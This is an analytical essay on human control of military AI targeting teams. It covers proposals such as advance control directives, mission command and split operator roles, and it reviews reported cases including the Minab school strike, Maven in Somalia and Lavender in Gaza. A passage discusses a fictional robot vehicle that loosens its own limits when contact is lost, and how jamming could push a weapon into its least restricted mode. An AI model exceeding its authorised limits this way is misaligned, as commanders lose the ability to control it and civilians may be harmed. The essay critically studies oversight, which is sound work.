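Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, with unarmed robots as teammates. Some soldiers said control was important but should not add to their workload, as it would if they had to approve many of the robots' actions. The researchers suggest prior control as one way to avoid this. The soldiers also felt less in control when they didn't know what a robot was doing out of sight, which advance planning alone would not solve. The trial recorded a few people's impressions and did not test whether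 prior control leads to better decisions.

The main problem is that the situation may change after people have made their decision. Suppose a planner allows drones to attack any truck that leaves an ammunition depot between two and four in the morning. If villagers fleeing a fire take the depot's trucks at three, the planner's rule still allows the drones to attack them.

Van Diggelen and colleagues reply that teams should combine both kinds of control, making as many decisions as possible in advance and letting a person adjust the plan at the last minute. This is sensible, but it requires a working radio link and someone with time to watch. Without those, the safest course is to use the machine only where little can change. The Dutch Goalkeeper gun, for example, fires automatically only at fast incoming missiles over open water, and few places in a land war are like that.

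### Can a commander give a machine orders as if it were an officer?

*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a more formal version of prior control, based on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would authorise what an autonomous system may do while nobody can supervise it. She would have to decide freely, know the relevant facts and be capable of judging the consequences. She would prepare in simulations, with fast machines slowed down and slow ones sped up until she could follow their choices. The directive should also cover failures to act, for example by specifying whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission should help people on a stranded ship.

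Devitt raises a serious objection to her analogy with medical directives. Much evidence indicates that these directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. She replies that engineers can limit a machine to a few functions that commanders can plan for, and that a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement.

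The first part of this reply is convincing for narrow tasks. The second part is less convincing, because medical directives can fail when circumstances change, as well as when patients change their minds. Similarly, a machine that follows the commander's orders exactly may do the wrong thing if the situation is no longer the one she had in mind. Patients usually have a relative or doctor who can interpret their wishes, but when a weapon is out of radio contact, nobody can interpret the commander's orders for it.

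Hepworth and colleagues borrow Devitt's term, meaningful human command, but base it on mission command, a philosophy common in Western armies. In mission command, the commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. They want machines to take on some of the subordinates' role. They argue that direct control wastes the machine's speed and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

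They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7 percent. When its message to the commander doesn't get through, the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the message finally arrives.

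The vehicle's choice is hard to fault, because waiting could have killed the soldier and the detour would exceed the limit by little more than a minute on a one-hour journey. But the vehicle loosened its own limits when it lost contact. The same rule would be dangerous in a weapon, because an enemy could push the weapon into its least restricted mode by jamming the radio. The commander's approval also came too late to be a check, because the vehicle was already partway through the detour.

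Supporters could reply that a human driver would have done the same, and that mission command exists for such cases. They could also separate flexible limits from fixed ones. A vehicle could choose a longer road without permission, but a weapon that lost contact could never add to its list of targets. That would answer much of the objection if someone could write the fixed limits precisely enough. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot yet measure, or even define, a machine's understanding of what its commander wants.

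### Separate people for the AI and the weapon

Another proposal divides the human work between two roles. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) compares autonomous weapons with elephants in ancient armies. The Greek king Pyrrhus had a driver, or mahout, control each elephant while soldiers fought from a tower on its back. In a modern force, AI operators would similarly watch how the models behave, and warfighters would plan the mission and supervise the weapons.

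The operators could run several models at once, compare their outputs, and replace or switch off one that was failing, so an enemy who had learned to fool one model would not necessarily defeat the whole system. Unlike Wood's handlers, who would work closely with one system, these operators would specialise in choosing among many.

With the two jobs divided, it could happen that neither person checks the target. A warfighter may assume that the operator has checked whether the AI is obeying the law, while the operator is watching displays of a neural network and may know little about the building it has selected. Feldman and colleagues could reasonably reply that one person doing both jobs would have too much to watch. The force would still have to say whether the warfighter or the operator checks the target, and give both the power to stop the attack.

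The plan looks weakest when the enemy jams the radio, because AI stand-ins trained by copying the human operators would then supervise the weapon. They might do well in familiar situations, but human operators are most valuable in unfamiliar ones. Feldman and colleagues provide a good example. In 266 BC the defenders of Megara covered pigs in tar, set them on fire and drove them at the besiegers' elephants, which fled. A stand-in trained by copying elephant drivers who had never seen a burning pig would have had no useful response to learn from them.

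The best answer is the proposed failsafe, ordinary software with fixed rules that could withdraw the weapon if its AI models behaved strangely or had gone unsupervised for too long. The software wouldn't need to recognise the pigs to do this. An enemy could send weapons home by jamming the radio, which a commander relying on them to hold a position might find unacceptable. The failsafe would still usually be better than leaving one AI model to supervise another that controls a weapon.

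Human control does not guarantee lawful conduct. Feldman and colleagues suggest that in "very special conditions" operators might choose models with unrestricted targeting. They would keep this choice under direct human control, with a time limit, but the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants has no exception for special conditions.

### Does slowing down for review cost lives?

The strongest argument against all these safeguards is that delay kills people too. A missile launcher that escapes during a review may fire on a town that evening. Van Diggelen and colleagues similarly argue that if an army refuses to use a robot because meaningful control can't be guaranteed in every situation, soldiers may have to face enemy fire in the robot's place.

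Whether review prevents more deaths than it causes depends on how well it works. Suppose again that 100 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, and that each wrong strike would kill three civilians. Suppose also that the reviewers don't reject any real targets, but that the delay lets 5 percent of the 900 real targets escape, and each one that escapes goes on to kill two people.

| | Independent sources | Same faulty database |
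|---|---|---|
| Wrong strikes prevented | 80 | 10 |
| Lives saved by preventing them | 240 | 30 |
| Real targets that escape | 45 | 45 |
| Lives lost because they escape | 90 | 90 |
| Net effect | 150 lives saved | 60 lives lost |

These numbers are invented, and counting civilian and soldier lives equally is a moral choice. An independent review would probably take longer, since somebody has to get the new image. In this example, it would still save lives overall unless more than about 13 percent of the real targets escaped. The objection is correct about the review that relies on the faulty database, because that review delays attacks without preventing many mistakes.

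Targets also differ in urgency. A ballistic missile leaves no time for discussion, so it makes sense to decide in advance how to respond to one. A headquarters building will usually still be there in an hour. Even for a mobile launcher, a force that had cut its targeting process from three hours to ten minutes could add twenty minutes of review and still be six times as fast as before.

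## What have military human-machine teams done in war?

On 28 February 2026, the US struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Twenty minutes of review might have been enough to take the school off the target list. The strike is the most closely studied failure of a human-machine team in war, but the Pentagon has kept its findings secret and nobody outside knows how much the machine contributed. Evidence from Somalia, Syria, Iraq, Gaza and Ukraine is thinner. Most of it comes from journalists and anonymous officials, and some of the officials have agencies or careers to protect.

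### The strike in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of it. The provincial governor put the strike on the school at about 10:45 in the morning, an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Teachers were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Abdollah Karyanipak was waiting at the front door for his two sons, both of whom died. He said he had arrived at about 11:20, so at least one of these times is wrong. Boys evidently attended the school, though most reports call it a girls' school.

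A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks (The New York Times, 2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran. By September the US military had not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

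Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. According to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead in March and later 168 children and 14 adults. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In late November, O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gave 156, including 120 children.

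Another UN document, from July, cites information that at least 168 people died in all. State media gave the same number for the children alone, so somebody may have confused the total with the number of children. The UN mission's count is probably the best available, because it comes from neither side in the war, but it isn't final.

### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images show that the Iranians fenced the building off from the base between 2013 and 2016. They also removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

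In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the Los Angeles Times report that uncovered this. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

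The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the database. Every location in it has a number and an agency that must keep the entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff.

The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the images behind the targeting were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the play area had been there for at least two years, so their age doesn't fully explain the mistake. To catch it, somebody would also have had to compare the images with older ones, or ask why a naval building had its own public entrances.

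As the war approached, planners added hundreds of locations to the target set, though it is unclear whether the school was one of them. The Post reported that the Maven Smart System suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. But The New York Times reported that Central Command officers created the coordinates for this strike, using DIA data that still labelled the building as military. The two reports may describe different steps, or one may be wrong.

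People had several chances to stop the attack. Legal advisers review proposed targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them. When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer images. Target vetting, a separate check on the underlying intelligence, is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has confirmed that the vetting took place.

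Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. The Pentagon's target-development platform issued the warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said the commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war.

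Armed forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three people.

### Did Maven cause the mistake?

Four news organisations have put the blame in different places:

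| Report | Main failure | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March | Analysts missed changes in the images and public information about the school | It might have caught the error |
| Los Angeles Times | The 2019 note sat in a tool with no link to the target database | Automated cross-checks might help in future |
| CNN, July | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Software gave the warnings |
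| Bloomberg, September | Some staff had too much confidence in Maven's recommendations | Maven recommended the site |

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the Semafor report, relies on former officers and people familiar with the campaign. They said the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was a fixed target that people would have selected long before. Officials gave The New York Times similar information and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

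Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of software that searches the internet and compares new images with old ones, but there is no sign that Maven did this for the school. He also reached his conclusion that the early speculation about AI was wrong less than three weeks after the strike, while investigators were still at work.

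Bloomberg's later report draws on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of the report, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff then trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site.

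These accounts are mostly compatible. An outdated database entry can mislead both the software and the people who read its output. If Maven took the site from the database, its list was not an independent check on that database.

It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The planners of 1999 trusted the CIA's wrong information without any algorithm, so Central Command's staff might also have trusted a list compiled by people. Even if all its calculations were correct, Maven could still have contributed to the strike by reducing the time staff spent on the list, which would have given them fewer chances to notice a sports field.

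"Over-reliance on AI" also describes only part of what CNN and Bloomberg reported. If both reports are right, people at Central Command accepted the software's recommendations but dismissed its warnings. A general tendency to trust machines can't explain why they dismissed the warnings, but a wish for more targets sooner can explain both behaviours. If that was the reason, a course on automation bias would not have helped much.

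The four reports are not fully independent. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, spoke to Semafor, the Post and the Los Angeles Times. Most of the other sources are anonymous, and each agency involved has reason to blame another. A source's loyalties might affect whether they stress Maven's role or the DIA's database.

Nobody has publicly identified the officer who approved the target. One person told the Post that the approved target was the school building itself, wrongly identified as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot nearby and did not know whether the missiles had hit the wrong building. It is also unclear whether Claude, which was still part of Maven at the time, processed anything about the site.

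The Pentagon could answer some of these questions. Cohen reports that its investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April. A US official said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The findings were still secret on 26 November.

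By early July, commanders had also not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts study all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said this stage almost always follows a notable strike. An official replied that the independent investigation had replaced it. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, while other officers were still choosing targets in the same war.

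### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for updating information on old targets before a strike.

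These changes address the right problem and support part of Albergotti's argument, since software probably could have flagged the school. They also suggest that before the strike Maven either lacked these checks or did them badly.

Maven still can't correct the official database. If it flags a school, a person has to change the entry, or the error will remain for the next user or program. Better warnings also won't help if commanders can bypass them as easily as they reportedly did in February. A stronger rule would block a nomination until someone had attached a recent image and signed for it. Central Command has not published how often the new checks flag a target or how often officers then remove it.

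### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether AI makes a campaign more or less dangerous to civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, compares the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia with the two years after. Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Manson's book. The comparison was possible because Airwars had counted reported US strikes in the country since 2007.

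The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out its figures. The last row follows from the first two:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
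| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this could be chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would occur roughly one time in four.

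The comparison can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes in the campaign. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports that Airwars counted 276 US strikes and ground operations during Trump's first term, compared with 67 under Bush and Obama together.

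Adjusting for the number of strikes wouldn't settle the matter either. Maven is meant to find more targets faster, so AI may have caused some of the additional strikes. Adjusting for them could remove the harm that the comparison is supposed to measure.

Monthly figures might help a little, because the rules changed before Maven arrived. If strikes had already jumped by then, Maven can't have caused the jump. A much better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. But the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it nearly impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

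Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians there, while US forces have confirmed 5.

The investigation therefore doesn't show that Maven killed civilians, but it weakens the claim that Maven protected them. A large improvement in precision should have lowered the deaths per strike unless something else pushed them up. Such an improvement would also have been surprising at the time because, according to Manson, the first Maven models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

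### A correct detection in Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of the surveillance was on the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

A man named Barakat, who was in the vehicle, told NPR that he and two friends were driving home after a day's work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim. It reviewed the case again after NPR investigated, but never released the result.

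If Barakat's account is right, an accuracy test would not count Maven's detection as a mistake, because the software correctly found a vehicle that people had missed. The fatal error was treating the people inside as enemies. Shabibi does not report what else the commander knew or how long he had to decide. But a helicopter crew near a raid may well see a newly detected vehicle as a threat, and without the software this one might have gone unnoticed. Better detection can therefore endanger civilians if people do not also get better at identifying what the software finds.

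### "No way of knowing"

The public learned of Maven's part in the Barisha attack only in 2026, from Manson's book. In a more recent case, the US military says it cannot establish whether AI played any part.

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

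Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A military spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

The second answer undermines the first, because finding no sign of AI in the file means very little if nobody recorded where it was used. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that none of them examined the technology used in choosing the target.

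Keeping such records should be possible. Frank Whitworth of the NGA said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If that label stayed with a target through nomination, approval and attack, investigators could look it up. But a label that recorded only whether AI was used would soon be useless, because nearly every strike may involve AI somewhere. The record for al-Rawi's case would need to show whether software had detected the car, ranked it as a target or only stored its location.

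The need for secrecy can justify withholding such a record from the public, but it doesn't justify failing to keep one. Without the record, the military can't tell whether its AI-assisted strikes kill more or fewer civilians than its other strikes, and neither critics nor supporters of the technology can test their claims.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known account of rapid approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza. Lavender, an AI tool for identifying people, at one point listed 37,000 Palestinians as potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, processed dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

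At 20 seconds each, the whole list would take about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one officer.

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the system in +972 Magazine in April 2024. He reported that the army approved it for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90 percent belonged to Hamas. If that share held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong to Hamas. Being listed did not necessarily mean being killed, and nobody has published how many of the 3,700 died.

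Lavender's accuracy may also have mattered less to civilians than the number of bystander deaths the army allowed. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a single junior member. In 100 such attacks, a 10 percent error rate would mean ten misidentified people, but the rule would have allowed up to 1,500 or 2,000 bystander deaths even if Lavender had made no errors.

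The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one, and said Lavender was merely a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The directives and the officer's account could both be accurate, because a rule that requires an examination doesn't guarantee a long one. The 20-second figure comes from an anonymous officer who described his own work at one stage of the war, so it may not be typical. Outsiders have not been able to check either account.

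### Why Ukrainian developers keep a person in targeting

Ukrainian drone companies have a strong incentive to automate because Russian jamming can cut the link between a pilot and a drone. Aero Center and the other companies that the Military Times group interviewed after Minab still want a person involved in targeting. Air Force Times reports that they consider the risk of harming civilians too high without one.

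They also have a practical reason, because automatic targeting misses many camouflaged targets. A person can find the targets the software misses and reject those it identifies wrongly.

These companies know the battlefield well, but they are describing their own products. Their views don't show how often Ukrainian pilots overrule the software, or how many civilians doing so has saved.

A drone pilot and an officer who approves targets at Central Command both count as a human in the loop. The pilot's job is also easier because the pilot usually watches one target on live video and may see a child walk into view. The officer who approved the school in Minab as a target may have had only an old image and a database entry, which would not have shown the children.

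### Has AI prevented harm?

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The technology could help protect them, as the Maven staff quoted earlier argued. For example, a check against public maps could take a school off a target list. But Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm overall, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published figures showing a reduction.

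AI may still have prevented some harm. A strike that kills children leaves evidence such as graves, witnesses and missile fragments, but a cancelled strike may be recorded only in a classified file. Public evidence will therefore tend to make any targeting system look worse than it is. The military is best placed to correct this because it can count the target nominations that officers withdrew after the software flagged a civilian site.

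AI may also have saved the lives of soldiers and civilians by helping US forces destroy weapons sooner. Two people familiar with its use told the Post that Maven and Claude together had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. No one has published an estimate of how many lives this may have saved. Nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers.

The teams have clearly handled targets in large numbers. US forces had hit 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the first month. Whitworth has said that a team of 20 people using Maven outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two produced the same number of targets, each member of the smaller team would have handled a hundred times as many.

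By July Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He was criticising strategy more than software, but his point affects any estimate of lives saved, because if additional strikes do not shorten a war, it is harder to argue that lives saved later offset the civilian deaths they cause.

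Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those errors faster, he said, and armed forces rarely ask for tools designed to prevent them. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. For Minab, that would mean giving the officers who choose the next targets the findings that Central Command has had since April.

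## Who answers for the team's mistakes, and what do the rules require?

The findings that Central Command has kept secret since April matter to lawyers as well as targeting staff. An attack that kills children is not automatically illegal. Whether anyone broke the law at Minab depends largely on what the strike's planners knew and what they could have checked.

### Three duties of an attacker

International humanitarian law places three main duties on an attacker. Distinction requires directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, including doing "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military.

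The duty of precaution appears in Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The US never ratified this treaty, but *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) explains that the duty binds it anyway as customary law, the rules states follow because they consider them legally required. Since 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has also required forces to presume a building is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

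If a database lists a school as a naval building, an officer who attacks it believes she is respecting distinction. Her proportionality assessment is worthless because she expects to kill no children. Even software that weighed harm against advantage perfectly would approve the attack if it used the same database. The duty of precaution addresses the mistake itself, because it concerns what she did to check the label. Most of the legal argument about Minab is therefore about precaution.

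Some precautions, such as warning civilians or changing the timing of an attack, work even when the data are wrong. A 2016 executive order, which Kumar quotes, lists both. The missile hit the school on a Saturday morning, and Saturday is a school day in Iran. At night the building would probably have been empty. Waiting may have been impractical on the first day of a war, but somebody should at least have considered it because the base was in a town.

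### What is "feasible" when a machine supplies the facts?

A check is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, given the time, information and technology available. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), the legal scholar Natali Gbele argues that AI doesn't change this standard but does change what it takes to meet it. A commander has to ask whether a building is military and whether the software and its data are reliable enough to determine that. Having a person approve the target isn't enough if opaque or poorly tested software filtered everything that person saw.

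This would be far too much to ask of a junior officer with seven minutes per target. She can't audit a computer-vision model or connect two databases. But what is feasible also depends on rank. Kumar cites commentators who argue that a measure beyond one commander's authority may be within a superior's, so the duty can extend to the top of the chain of command. On this reading, linking the analyst's 2019 note about the school to the target database was a precaution the law required of whoever had the money and authority to do it.

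The speed of AI makes the standard harder to apply. A commander could say that nobody had time to check each of 1,000 targets properly in a day. That is a weak excuse for hitting a fixed building on the first day of the war, because the attackers chose both the date and the number of targets. A ship's crew has a much stronger excuse when a missile is coming towards it.

Better tools also raise the standard for what counts as feasible. Gbele notes that journalists identified the school from public sources, so the check was probably feasible in February. Now that Maven can reportedly help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, a commander who bypasses that function will find it harder to claim she did everything feasible.

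The Law of War Manual gives commanders a possible defence, because it requires people to decide "in good faith based on the information available to them at the time". It makes more sense to read "available" as including what a reasonable search would have found, not only what was on the officer's screen. Otherwise, officers would have less to answer for when poor software showed them less. A duty to verify would also achieve very little if an attacker could meet it with the information she already had. According to Kumar, several countries, including Australia, France and the Netherlands, interpret this duty as requiring accurate intelligence on protected sites before an attack.

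### Was Minab a crime?

Many of the published analyses conclude that the US, as a state, probably broke the law. Kumar reports that more than 100 international law experts based in the US reached that conclusion in a joint statement on 2 April. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the strike a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". (Kumar works for Human Rights Watch, so these are not fully separate opinions.)

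There is more disagreement about individuals, because criminal guilt depends on a person's state of mind:

| State of mind | What it would mean at Minab | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable mistake | Staff made every feasible check and the building still looked military | No violation |
| Negligence | Staff should have noticed the risk but did not | Violation by the state, and possible discipline for individuals |
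| Recklessness | Someone knew there was a serious risk of hitting civilians and went ahead | A war crime as international tribunals have read the law, but not as the US military generally reads it |
| Intent | Someone knew it was a school | A war crime on either reading |

A failure to take precautions is not automatically a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts "willfully", though some legal scholars disagree. The US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. After US aircraft hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military accepted that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but said that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

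Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, argues that the failure to verify was so apparent, and its result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff either intended such an attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. This comes close to inferring guilt from the size of the error. An obvious mistake is good evidence that staff should have seen the risk, which is negligence, but someone who trusted the database and never thought about its age did not consciously accept that risk.

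CNN's July report, published after Bo wrote, is stronger evidence of recklessness. If commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date, they knew of a risk, though they could argue that the warnings were general and did not identify this building. But the jurist Antonio Cassese, whom Kumar quotes, gave the example of a person who shells a town despite a high and unjustifiable risk to civilians, and who can be guilty without intending any deaths. Similarly, a commander who dismisses a warning about hundreds of targets may know that some are probably wrong without knowing which.

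A machine's warnings can therefore become evidence against the people who ignored them. An armed force that feared prosecution might then prefer software that gave fewer warnings. Bo offers a good answer to this, arguing that failing to set up a targeting platform to use recent data would itself violate the duty of precaution.

Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, also asks why Iran had a school beside a military site. Defenders must also keep civilians away from military targets as far as feasible, but a failure to do so doesn't release the attacker from its own duties. The question would matter more if a missile aimed at the base had gone astray, but Kumar writes that the available evidence suggests deliberate strikes on most buildings in the compound, including the school.

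### What the UN mission found

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, created in 2022, reported on 17 September 2026 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the US had carried out the Minab strike and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It considered the strike a war crime. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) describes the finding as one of an indiscriminate attack that resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target.

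The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd. Central Command denies carrying out that strike. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the two strikes together killed at least 178 civilians.

CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) points out that "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and that the mission cannot bring criminal cases. The US did not reply to the mission's request for information, so the mission had to judge recklessness without the Pentagon's cooperation, although the Pentagon's records are the best evidence of what anybody knew. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". He may well be right, but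 that would rule out only intent, not recklessness.

Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law cannot give the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack. That was a fair point in March, but nine months later the main obstacle to clarity is that the Pentagon has not published what it knows.

The US would probably bring any prosecution under the military's own criminal code, which does not list specific war crimes. The code's murder and manslaughter offences are a poor fit for a targeting error. According to an analysis on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026), a charge under Article 92 of the code is more realistic. Prosecutors would need to prove that someone culpably neglected a duty, but not that anyone intended to hit a school. Kumar's review of past strikes suggests that even an Article 92 prosecution is unlikely, since the Pentagon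 has disciplined people in only a few cases.

A state that violates the laws of war also owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The US usually makes voluntary payments without admitting wrongdoing, and Kumar does not think these payments meet that standard. Iranian families would not need to identify a guilty officer for the US to owe them reparation.

### Does a team leave nobody responsible?

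Some philosophers think that when a machine causes harm, there may be nobody it is fair to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and users of a learning machine may be unable to predict what it will do, and that people do not normally blame each other for what they could neither foresee nor control. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if one commits an atrocity, its programmers could not have predicted the choice, its commander did not make it, and punishing the weapon would be meaningless.

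In a human-machine team, having an officer approve each target doesn't avoid the problem if she has only a ranked list and a few minutes to decide. She then has little more control than Sparrow's commander, and her signature only makes her a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when the system fails.

The best reply is that people can often foresee a kind of error without foreseeing the particular one. Even without knowing about this school, people at Central Command could have known that a database with manual entries from the 1980s onwards would contain outdated labels. A commander who uses software that draws on such a database should expect some wrong targets and arrange checks to find them. Designers can foresee the same problem, and they decide whether the screen shows the date of each entry. This reply works less well for an AI agent that invents a new method of attack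 during a cyber operation, because even the kind of error may be new.

Minab suggests a different difficulty, that too many people were partly responsible. The analyst, the agency in charge of the database entry, the targeting staff and the commanders could each say, with some justification, that somebody else should have caught the mistake. A criminal court judges one person's state of mind at a time, so several people's moderate failures may together cause a terrible result without anyone being convicted.

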